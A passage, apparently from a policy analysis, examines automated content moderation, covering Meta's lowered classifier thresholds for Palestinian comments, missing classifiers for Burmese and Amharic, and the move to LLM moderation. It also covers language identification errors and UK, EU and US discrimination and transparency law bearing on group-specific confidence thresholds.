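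Ynetnews' *Meta struggles to police rules amid Israel-Gaza war* gives the thresholds from that report. Meta normally hid a comment when its classifier was at least 80% confident it was hostile. It lowered the threshold to 40% for the region and then to 25% for Palestinians. A Meta spokesperson said that more of the comments from Palestinians broke the rules. Employees objected on an internal forum for Muslim staff. One wrote that Meta's words and actions seemed "completely opposed", since it had publicly promised to apply its policies equally around the world.

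This was a group threshold based on location, and it made hiding the default for uncertain comments. If the classifier's scores were accurate, 60% to 75% of the comments scoring between 0.25 and 0.40 were harmless, and Meta hid comments in that range only when they came from the Palestinian territories. If the aim is to minimise expected harm, an 80% threshold implies that hiding a harmless comment is four times as bad as leaving up a hostile one, whereas a 25% threshold implies that leaving up a hostile comment is three times as bad as hiding a harmless one.

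Meta's explanation could justify part of the change. A classifier's scores reflect how common hostile comments were in its training data, so if hostility becomes more common, the same score means a comment is more likely to be hostile. If the comments were otherwise similar, a score of 0.25 would mean an 80% chance that a comment was hostile once hostile comments rose from 1% of the total to about 11%. To check this, Meta would have needed a labelled sample of recent comments from the territories. The published accounts mention no such check and don't give the number of harmless comments Meta hid.

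The classifier's scores may also have been unreliable, since Schechner and colleagues reported that Meta's tools had struggled with Palestinian Arabic. If the scores separated hostile comments from harmless ones poorly in that dialect, lowering the threshold would have hidden many harmless comments for each additional hostile one it caught. Automatic translation made errors too. In some Instagram profiles, it turned the word "Palestinian", an emoji and a harmless Arabic phrase into "Palestinian terrorists".

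Hebrew comments got the opposite treatment. In September 2023, Meta marked BSR's recommendation on Hebrew classifiers as complete, noting that it had launched one for hostile speech (Meta, 2023). The next month, according to a Wall Street Journal report quoted by The Intercept (2023), Meta acknowledged internally that it had not been using this classifier on Instagram comments because it had too little data for the classifier to work properly. Meta could have launched the classifier without using it on comments, so the public could learn little from the "complete" status about whether Hebrew comments were covered. Meta (2024) later said that it had increased its moderation resources for Hebrew after the attack.

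When its tools were unreliable, Meta did not run that classifier on Hebrew comments but hid more comments from the Palestinian territories. Poor testing in a language can therefore lead to either less screening or more hidden comments.

Meta also confirmed to the Oversight Board that it had lowered the confidence needed to automatically remove content from Israel and Gaza in every language. The change covered its rules on graphic violence, hate speech, incitement and bullying.

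### When a classifier also decides the appeal

In November 2023 an Instagram user posted a video of dead and injured people, including children, after a strike on or near Al-Shifa hospital in Gaza. Meta's systems removed the video as too graphic, then automatically rejected the user's appeal because the classifiers had "a high confidence level" that the video broke the rules. The Oversight Board's *Al-Shifa Hospital* decision records that Meta restored the video, behind a warning screen, only after the Board took up the case.

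Meta then said it could not tell whether the video showed internal organs, which its rules prohibited, though the classifier had been confident. Meta added that even if the video did show them, the post should have stayed up with a warning because it was meant to raise awareness.

An automated appeal of this kind offers little protection against confident errors, because the confidence that led the classifier to remove a video also leads it to reject the appeal. Lowering the threshold may not have caused this particular removal, since a classifier confident enough to reject the appeal might also have removed the video under the old threshold.

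The Board accepted that a crisis can justify temporary restrictions, but not that it can justify a policy of removing graphic posts that document or condemn possible war crimes. It called Meta's decision to withhold strikes for some automatic removals helpful but insufficient. By December 11, nine weeks after the attack, Meta had not restored its earlier thresholds. The Daily Beast's *Meta Oversight Board Reverses Decision to Take Down 2 Israel-Hamas Videos* reports that the company accepted the ruling but planned no concrete policy changes to its automated moderation.

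People who want a post removed can have the same problem. In the Oversight Board's *Multiple Case Decision*, users had asked Meta to take down three posts, and automated tools closed their appeals without human review.

These decisions show that automated appeals failed to get a person's attention, but not how often this happens or whether it is more common in Arabic. Larger collections of complaints don't show this either. In *Meta's Broken Promises*, Human Rights Watch (2023) reviewed 1,050 cases of what it considered censorship from more than 60 countries. It called the censorship of Palestinian voices systemic, but said its cases were not necessarily representative. *Israel and Palestine*, by the free-expression group ARTICLE 19, alleged without measuring either error rate that Meta was still removing too much content about Palestine two years after BSR's review, while inflammatory speech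 in Hebrew was "running rampant".

### Languages with no classifier

If a platform has no classifier for a language, posts usually stay up until someone reports them and a reviewer who understands the language checks them. In effect, the platform abstains on every post and allows it by default. TechCentral, citing the Haugen documents, reported that in 2020 Facebook had no misinformation classifier for Burmese and no hate speech classifier for Amharic or Oromo, two of Ethiopia's main languages.

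The table adds details from the Associated Press, from Vice and from Kissane, in *Meta in Myanmar, Part III*, who quotes the leaked documents.

| Country | What Facebook lacked | What the accounts report |
|---|---|---|
| Myanmar | A classifier for misinformation in Burmese | It failed to stop the spread of hate speech against the Rohingya minority |
| Ethiopia | Hate-speech classifiers for Amharic and Oromo | One post was still up months later, with over 6,000 likes |
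| Afghanistan | A list of local slurs, and its hate-speech rules in Dari and Pashto | It acted on 0.23% of hate speech |
| India | Moderators and filters with knowledge of Hindi and Bengali | Moderators never flagged anti-Muslim hate speech from a Hindu nationalist group |

Facebook estimated internally that it acted on about two in every 1,000 hateful posts in Afghanistan. Kissane notes that the highest removal rate for hate speech in the documents is 5%. Even a classifier with many false positives might have found more of this abuse, but it would also have removed harmless posts, as happened in Arabic.

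Facebook had put Ethiopia at its highest risk level and repeatedly promised to devote resources to monitoring it. In Vice's report, researchers and journalists said that hate was still spreading unchecked there and that the platform was stoking ethnic conflict. Timnit Gebru, a former leader of Google's AI ethics work, said the company was doing "absolutely nothing". In Myanmar, critics blamed Facebook for facilitating genocide in 2017. The lack of classifiers is documented, but these accounts do not measure how much violence the posts caused.

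This kind of harm is also harder to count than wrongful removal. BSR found that Meta had no specific measure of how much violating content it missed. Appeals reveal little of it, and people endangered by a post may never see it, so they can't report it. An operator who relies on complaints will therefore tend to notice wrongful removals first.

### Why "13% fewer mistakes" does not settle the question

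Meta has since moved much of this work to language models. In March 2026 it said it would cut its use of outside moderation firms (Bloomberg, *Meta to Reduce Role of Outside Content Moderators in Favor of AI*, 2026). Language models had already replaced about half of human review requests in 2025, according to The Decoder's *Meta employees warn AI moderation rollout is too fast*, which summarises Financial Times reporting. Meta planned to raise that share above 90% for some types of content by the end of 2026.

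In November 2026 Meta employees told the Guardian that the change had gone badly. *Meta's Content Moderation Said to Be Severely Broken* (Dupré, 2026) relays their claims that the AI systems miss nuance, particularly outside English, and remove posts that should stay up. The employees also said that users find it harder to get mistakes corrected. *Meta Insiders Concerned Over A.I. Content Moderation Push* (Heer, 2026) quotes the Guardian's description of "skeleton teams", some of which had lost half or two-thirds of their staff.

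Meta replied that in its latest tests the new systems made 13% fewer mistakes than humans on average when enforcing its rules, and found 10% more violations. It added that users can appeal. Both the employees and Meta could be right, because the average can improve while results in some languages get worse. For example, if human reviewers made 900 mistakes in well-tested languages and 100 in poorly tested ones, and AI made 740 and 130, the total would fall by 13%, but mistakes in the poorly tested languages would rise by 30%.

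Even a 13% improvement in every language could leave some with poor moderation. If reviewers who don't know a dialect are wrong on 40% of its posts, 13% fewer mistakes would still leave an error rate of about 35%. The 13% figure also depends on who decided which answers were mistakes. heise reports in *Meta increasingly relies on AI moderation instead of human reviewers* that Meta trained the models partly on reviewers' past decisions in appeals. If those reviewers misread a dialect, the models may repeat their errors, and a test based on the same reviewers' labels would not reveal them.

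The comparison is also between AI and human reviewers, but users depend on the whole system, including the people who handle uncertain posts and appeals. A better model could make fewer mistakes and still leave users worse off if nobody who reads their language is available to correct the rest. To answer the employees' claim, Meta would have to publish false-positive and miss rates for each language, along with how often and how quickly a person reviews an appeal. EU rules on publishing reviewer numbers by language cover the EU's official languages, which do not include Arabic, Burmese or Amharic.

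Counts by outside groups give only a rough warning. *Meta insiders warn AI moderation push risks sweeping political consequences* (2026), a bdnews24 summary of the Guardian's story, reports that the monitoring group Repro Uncensored recorded 210 account takedowns on Meta's platforms in 2025 and 657 in the first half of 2026. The monthly rate rose about sixfold, but part of the rise could come from more people reporting takedowns to the group, and the figures aren't broken down by language. The civil-society network APC warns in *Meta's AI ambitions and platform integrity in South Asia* that weaker safety teams could expose people in South Asia to more online abuse and offline persecution. APC bases this forecast on past failures rather than on measurements of the new systems.

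### What EFF and the Oversight Board propose

EFF wants automated systems to help human moderators rather than replace them. In July 2026, it recommended regular bias audits, with particular attention to conflict zones and languages with little training data, and prompt decisions on appeals by human moderators. EFF endorses the Santa Clara Principles, under which companies should automate removals only with "sufficiently high confidence in the quality and accuracy of those processes".

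If a company applied that principle to each language separately, it could not let a classifier remove posts in Palestinian Arabic until it had tested the classifier on that dialect. Lowering the threshold during a crisis would require new tests. The principle does not cover what to do with posts in the meantime. If the company has too few reviewers and leaves everything up, it risks repeating the failures in Myanmar and Ethiopia. EFF's proposals therefore depend on hiring reviewers who know the language, and enough of them to handle a surge like the one in May 2021.

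EFF also acknowledges that automation can spare moderators from traumatic material and might become more accurate over time. The Oversight Board sees a similar potential benefit for languages with little training data. On October 1, 2026, the Board announced research into how companies should use language models for moderation in *Respecting Human Rights When Using LLMs in Content Moderation*. It asked for evidence on languages with little training data, on when to send posts to people, and on how to audit the models. The Board has had early, confidential access to Meta's new system and has called for independent oversight of the transition and enough data to judge performance, but the October announcement contains no results by language.

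## Identifying a user's group, and when the law allows its use

A system can apply a group threshold only if it can identify the group when the message arrives. It can usually detect the language from the text, but makes more mistakes on short, mixed or informal messages. It can only guess at a speaker's ethnicity, and acting on such guesses risks breaking discrimination law. The law is more permissive about setting thresholds by language, and about using ethnicity only to test a classifier. The evidence on language identification below comes from general text, not moderation, and the main legal study analyses hypothetical systems.

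### How software identifies a language

A typical language identifier breaks a message into words and short sequences of letters. It has learned from labelled text how common each piece is in each language, and it combines these clues into a score for every language it covers. In a simple version,

score for language L = log(share of messages in L) + Σ log(frequency of each piece in L),

and the identifier picks the language with the highest score.

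The language of a long message is easier to identify because the clues add up. If the pieces of a message are independent and each is 1.5 times as common in Swahili as in the next most likely language, 20 pieces together are more than 3,000 times as likely in Swahili, but three are only about 3.4 times as likely. Some short messages have no single right answer, such as "No", which is a complete reply in English, Spanish and Italian.

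Many language identifiers return one language for the whole text, so they may label a Tamil insult inside an English sentence as English. An identifier trained on Hindi in Devanagari script has little basis for recognizing Hindi written in Latin letters. Closely related varieties share many sentences, so a short post may be equally correct in Indonesian and Malay, or in two dialects of Arabic. Identifiers also can't return a language they don't cover.

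Low average error rates can still mean many errors for small languages. Laurie Burchell and colleagues reported in 2023 that their open language identifier had an average F1 of 0.93 across 201 languages and a false-positive rate of only 0.033%. Suppose 100 of a platform's million daily messages are in a small language. At that false-positive rate, the identifier would wrongly assign about 330 other messages to it. Even if the identifier found all 100 correct messages, fewer than one in four of the messages given that language's threshold would be in the language.

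*CommonLID* (2026) describes a test set of human-labelled web text in 109 languages. None of the eight common language identifiers it compares performed well on every kind of text, and the paper concludes that earlier tests overestimate accuracy on web text for many languages. An operator therefore has to test the identifier on its own messages before using it to set thresholds.

### When a message gets the wrong threshold

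In an invented example, an operator sets a confidence threshold of 0.80 for English and 0.95 for Swahili, because the classifier makes more confident mistakes in Swahili. Someone posts a threat in Swahili with a few English words, and the classifier labels it harmless with a confidence of 0.88. The system sends the post to a reviewer if the language identifier labels it Swahili, but publishes it if the identifier labels it English.

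Now suppose the identifier mistakes 100 of 1,000 Swahili messages for English, and the operator's target is a selective error of 5%.

| Language according to the identifier | Swahili messages | Decided automatically | Wrong decisions | Selective error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Swahili | 900 | 450 | 18 | 4.0% |
| English | 100 | 90 | 18 | 20.0% |
| Both | 1,000 | 540 | 36 | 6.7% |

The classifier misses the target for Swahili speakers, but an audit that relies on the identifier's labels would report 4%. It would count the other 18 errors as English, and they would barely change the English average. To avoid this, people who read the languages have to label each audited message's language as well as whether it is harmful.

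The same problem limits conformal guarantees. If an operator fits a threshold on messages that the identifier labels as Swahili, the guarantee covers future messages with that label, not all messages written in Swahili.

One safeguard is to apply the strictest threshold among the likely languages. If the identifier gave the threatening post a 60% chance of being English and a 40% chance of being Swahili, the system would apply the Swahili threshold of 0.95 and defer the post. This also makes it harder for abusers to get a looser threshold by adding a few English words. However, the system would defer more short and mixed-language messages.

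### Why dialect and ethnicity are harder to detect

Dialects have no sharp boundaries, and people switch between them depending on whom they are addressing. A post may contain one feature of African American English in an otherwise standard sentence, and annotators may reasonably disagree about how to label its dialect. Software can also make mistakes with dialects. Su Lin Blodgett and Brendan O'Connor reported in 2017 that language identifiers recognised tweets as English less reliably when the tweets were in African American English.

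Even a fairly accurate dialect detector would make many mistakes when the dialect is uncommon. Suppose 50 of 1,000 posts are in the dialect, and a detector picks out 80% of them but also wrongly picks out 5% of the rest. It would pick out 40 posts in the dialect and about 48 others, so more than half of the posts it picked out would not be in the dialect.

Inferring a user's ethnicity adds another source of error. Many Black Americans write online in standard English, and many people who aren't Black use words from African American English. Location is no better a guide, since people of several ethnic groups live in most places.

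Inferring an author's race is also more intrusive than detecting a post's language. Detecting that a post is in Swahili reveals little beyond what any reader can see. But recording that an author is probably Black creates sensitive data about a person who may never have disclosed their race, and a leak or a government request could expose it.

### Using group labels only for testing

An operator can test for unequal treatment without labelling every user. It can pay speakers of a dialect to write or annotate test messages, or ask volunteers to state their ethnicity and share some posts. The test needs only a few hundred or a few thousand labelled messages. The group labels don't affect decisions about anyone's posts, and the operator can delete them after the test.

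Labels used for testing can also contain more errors than labels used to set thresholds. Suppose a classifier wrongly flags 20% of harmless posts in a dialect and 5% of other harmless posts. If one in five posts labelled as dialect is mislabelled, the measured rate for the dialect is 0.8 × 20% + 0.2 × 5% = 17%, so the gap is still obvious. If the operator used the same labels to choose thresholds, one in five of those posts would get a threshold meant for another group.

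The test result can then guide changes that apply to everyone, such as retraining the classifier or hiring reviewers who know the dialect.

### UK law: a shared threshold and a separate one can both discriminate

*Unequal Uncertainty*, by Holli Sargeant and four colleagues (August 2025), applies the UK's Equality Act 2010 to systems that abstain. The Act covers services to the public, including social media. It protects characteristics such as race, religion, sex, disability and sexual orientation. Language is not a protected characteristic, but race includes ethnic and national origins, which often go together with language.

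Indirect discrimination occurs when a neutral rule puts people who share a protected characteristic at a particular disadvantage and the rule has no adequate justification. A single confidence threshold could meet this definition in three steps:

1. The user identifies the rule, such as "send posts to review when confidence is below 0.9".
2. The user shows that the rule puts the group at a disadvantage. For instance, its members' posts may wait for review more often, which delays their speech and may cost them income.
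3. The platform fails to show that the rule is a proportionate way to achieve a legitimate aim, such as accurate moderation.

Sargeant and colleagues accept that the second step depends on the facts, because experienced reviewers may interpret a post better than the classifier does. They expect platforms to fail the third step, since the harm to protected groups may outweigh the gain in accuracy and a less discriminatory method may exist. They therefore reject abstention based on uncertainty as a lawful solution to discrimination.

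Direct discrimination means treating someone less favourably because of a protected characteristic. A platform generally can't justify it, however good its motives. If a platform deferred posts by Black users when the classifier's confidence was below 0.95, and everyone else's when it was below 0.90, more of the Black users' posts would wait for review. Swapping the thresholds would put everyone else at the same disadvantage. Sargeant and colleagues warn that explicit group-based handling "may itself constitute direct discrimination". The Act permits some proportionate "positive action" to reduce a group's disadvantage, and a platform might try to defend a race-based threshold on that ground, but Sargeant and colleagues leave most defences out of their analysis.

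They also argue that a shared threshold could be direct discrimination if low confidence is a close enough stand-in for a protected characteristic. This argument is weaker because UK courts have traditionally required an exact correspondence between the stand-in and the characteristic, and classifiers are unsure about posts by people from every group. They conclude that indirect discrimination will probably be easier to prove.

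An operator who sets thresholds by race to correct indirect discrimination may commit direct discrimination. Thresholds by language carry less legal risk. Because language isn't a protected characteristic, a court would probably treat them as possible indirect discrimination, which the law allows the operator to justify. The obvious evidence would be measured error rates in each language. The justification would be weak if the operator had set a stricter threshold without testing the classifier, or had nobody to review the extra deferrals.

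UK data protection law also restricts decisions made without meaningful human involvement. Sargeant and colleagues describe a general ban, with exceptions, on solely automated decisions that have legal or similarly significant effects, and they think some moderation decisions could have such effects. The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaces that ban with a looser rule that requires safeguards, but it keeps tighter limits on decisions based on sensitive data such as ethnicity. Those limits are a further reason not to use inferred ethnicity to set a live classifier's threshold.

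### Would a warning to reviewers be fairer?

Sargeant and colleagues prefer selective friction to what they call selective abstention. When confidence is below the threshold, selective abstention hides the classifier's prediction and the reviewer decides without it. Selective friction instead shows the reviewer the prediction and its confidence, as a warning to think carefully.

The paper's comparison assumes that a person makes every final decision. If people review only deferred posts, friction changes what they see, but each deferred post still waits in the queue, so friction does not remove the delay that the paper counts as a disadvantage. An AI chat usually has no reviewer to warn.

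A warning also helps only if reviewers respond to it sensibly, and the studies the paper reviews suggest they may not. People often follow a model's recommendation even when it is wrong, and sometimes do worse than the model would have alone. Many struggle to interpret confidence scores. In a study by Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, a small group of decision-makers improved on an algorithm by overriding it, but most overrides either were no better than random ones or favoured groups that were already better off.

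Suppose a reviewer working alone is right about 80% of deferred posts, while the classifier's uncertain predictions are right about 60%. If the reviewer accepts the prediction in half of the cases and judges the rest independently, accuracy falls to 0.5 × 60% + 0.5 × 80% = 70%, whereas hiding the prediction would keep it at 80%. If the reviewer doesn't know the dialect and is right only half the time, the same behaviour raises accuracy from 50% to 55%, but a reviewer who knows the dialect would help much more.

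Interfaces that make people think before accepting a model's recommendation may work better than a displayed number. In a 2021 experiment cited by the paper, Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos found that people relied less on wrong recommendations when the interface did this, for example by asking for their own decision before showing the model's. But people liked the most effective designs least. A moderation operator could have reviewers record a judgement before seeing the prediction, and compare their accuracy in each language with that of reviewers who never see the prediction.

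Sargeant and colleagues also assume that the confidence scores are well calibrated, which an operator can't take for granted outside English. To show that friction is the fairer option, an operator would therefore need to test the scores in each language, as it would to set a group threshold.

### EU law: sensitive data for finding bias

EU data protection law restricts the processing of "special categories" of personal data, which include racial or ethnic origin, religious beliefs and sexual orientation, but not language. The ordinary data protection rules therefore apply when an operator records that a post is in Romanian. Using the post to infer that its author is Roma falls under the restriction, because the EU's Court of Justice held in 2022 that the restriction also covers information that indirectly reveals a sensitive characteristic.

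In July 2026, the EU changed its rules on using such data to detect bias. Article 10(5) of the AI Act had allowed this only for providers of high-risk AI systems, a category that generally doesn't include content moderation. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) deletes that paragraph and adds Article 4a, which also covers the providers and users of other AI systems. The changes took effect on July 27, according to *Rewriting the rules of AI* from the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals.

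The permission remains narrow. The EU AI Act's *Article 4a* allows the use of sensitive data only where it is strictly necessary to detect and correct bias that is likely to affect health, safety or fundamental rights, or to cause illegal discrimination. The operator also has to:

- show that other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not do the job;
- secure and pseudonymise the data, and limit who can see it;
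- keep the data from other parties;
- delete it once the bias has been corrected or the retention period has ended, whichever comes first;
- record why using it was necessary.

The third condition appears to rule out giving the raw data to an outside auditor. The article also doesn't require anyone to test classifiers that aren't high-risk. The National Law Review reported that in January 2026, before the law passed, two EU data protection bodies asked legislators to set clear limits on the permission and keep it to what was strictly necessary.

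Article 4a fits a test far better than it fits a live group threshold. Choosing a threshold by ethnicity would require the system to infer every sender's ethnicity for as long as the threshold was in use. That is hard to reconcile with the requirements of strict necessity and deletion, though an operator might argue that such a threshold "corrects" bias.

Separately, EU law bans direct and indirect discrimination by racial or ethnic origin in access to services. The EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights also lists language as a ground of discrimination. The Digital Services Act (DSA), the EU's main law on online platforms, requires platforms to pay due regard to Charter rights when they enforce their rules. That duty doesn't forbid thresholds by language, but a platform should be able to explain why speakers of one language face more deferrals.

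### What platforms have to report by language

Articles 15 and 42 of the DSA require very large platforms to publish the accuracy of their automated moderation in each official EU language, along with the number and language skills of their reviewers. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2024/2835* (2024) sets the format, which includes accuracy, precision and recall, where recall is the share of rule-breaking posts that the system catches. Platforms count a reviewer as qualified in a language at level B2 (upper intermediate), which may not be enough to recognise slang or a reclaimed insult.

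The regulation also has a rule for mixed languages. If a video has German speech and English subtitles, the platform counts it under the language that contains the violation, or under both if both do. This works for a report written afterwards, but a live system can't choose a threshold this way because no violation has been identified yet in either language.

The first reports in the new format cover the second half of 2025. Trujillo, Tessa and Cresci (2026), in *Disarranged Harmonization of Transparency Reporting by Social Media Platforms*, checked those of eight platforms. The last column of the table is not in their paper. It follows from the other figures if a platform measured all three on one sample. Misses and false positives together make up all the errors, so

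share of rule-breaking posts = (1 − accuracy) ÷ [(1 − recall) + recall × (1 − precision) ÷ precision].

| Platform | Figures broken down by | Accuracy / precision / recall | Implied share of rule-breaking posts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Facebook | 24 languages | 1.00 / 0.96 / 0.52 | About 1% or less |
| Instagram | 24 languages | 1.00 / 0.97 / 0.73 | About 2% or less |
| LinkedIn | 22 languages | 0.99 / 0.98 / 0.87 | 7% |
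| X | 7 languages | 0.9884 / 0.998 / 0.9865 | 75% |
| TikTok | Country | 0.918 / 0.976 / 0.938 | 96% |
| Snapchat | Country | 0.84 / 0.94 / 0.95 | 145% (impossible) |
| YouTube, user content | Country | 0.9892 / 0.8635 / 0.0015 | 1% |
| Pinterest | Neither | 0.92 / 0.96 / 0.93 | 74% |

Only Facebook and Instagram covered all 24 official languages. LinkedIn's entry is uncertain because Trujillo and colleagues say in one place that it reported by language and in another that it reported by country. Snapchat said it doesn't generally track the language of content, so it would need to add language identification before setting thresholds by language. Country is a poor substitute for language, since Belgium has three official languages and many people in Germany post in Turkish or Arabic.

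The implied shares suggest that the platforms measured different things. A sample in which 96% of posts break the rules can't be ordinary traffic, and probably consists of posts that a system had already flagged. Snapchat's precision, recall and accuracy can't all come from one sample. Its precision and recall imply that at most about 11% of decisions were wrong, but its accuracy implies 16%. Snapchat may have averaged the figures over different systems or countries.

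Accuracy is the least informative of the three, because most posts break no rule. Facebook reported accuracy that rounds to 100% while its systems caught only 52% of rule-breaking content.

The European Commission's *Harmonised transparency reports under the DSA bring enhanced clarity* (2026) says the new format makes platforms easier to compare, which may be true for the number of removals but not yet for accuracy by language. The template has no field for the share of posts that a classifier defers, so readers can't tell from the reports whether a shared threshold makes speakers of some languages wait longer. Platforms are asked to describe how error rates vary between demographic groups only "where possible".

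Meta's reviewers for languages such as Spanish and Portuguese also handle content from outside the EU, so counting them all overstates how many are available to EU users.

### US law: less protection in private moderation

US law distinguishes disparate treatment, which is treating people differently because of a trait such as race, from disparate impact, where a neutral rule harms one group more than others without sufficient justification. Setting different thresholds by race would be disparate treatment, while a shared threshold that deferred more posts by Black users could have a disparate impact.

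Employment law has the closest parallel to a group threshold. Employers can be liable if a neutral test excludes one race disproportionately and they can't show that the test is necessary for the job. But since 1991, US federal law has also banned employers from using different cut-off scores by race on employment tests. So, as in the UK, the simplest way to correct an unequal result can be illegal.

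These employment rules don't apply to how a platform treats its users' posts, and other federal laws only partly cover private moderation. The 1964 ban on discrimination in public accommodations names places such as hotels, restaurants and theatres, and courts have mostly declined to apply it to websites. An 1866 law, now called Section 1981, bans racial discrimination in contracts, which could include a platform's agreement with its users. It covers only intentional discrimination, and the Supreme Court ruled in 2020 that a claimant must show the loss would not have happened without the discrimination. Section 1981 could therefore apply to thresholds explicitly set by race, but not to a single threshold for everyone that merely has unequal effects.

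Such cases are hard to win. In 2023 a federal judge in California dismissed a suit by Black and Hispanic creators who said YouTube's algorithms restricted their videos because of race, finding their allegations insufficient. Platforms can also invoke Section 230, which shields many moderation decisions from lawsuits, and the First Amendment, which the Supreme Court said in 2024 protects platforms' choices about which posts to include in their feeds.

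Organisations that receive federal money face an additional ban on discrimination by race, colour or national origin. But the Supreme Court ruled in 2001 that private parties can't sue under that law over disparate impact alone, and an executive order of April 2025 told federal agencies to give disparate-impact enforcement low priority. A public agency that used a guard model with thresholds by race would also have to meet the Constitution's strictest test for racial classifications.

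Federal law distinguishes language from national origin. Spanish speakers come from many countries, and people of Mexican origin may speak only English. Courts have generally not treated a rule about language as national-origin discrimination in itself, but they may do so if the rule is a pretext for it.

California is an exception because its Unruh Civil Rights Act, which applies to online businesses, lists "primary language" among the protected characteristics. The act generally requires intentional discrimination, so a neutral threshold with unequal effects would probably not violate it, but a stricter threshold set specifically for Spanish might. Federal protections for platforms could still defeat a claim under the act. An operator with users in California therefore can't assume that language-specific thresholds are legally safe, and should keep the test results that led to each one.
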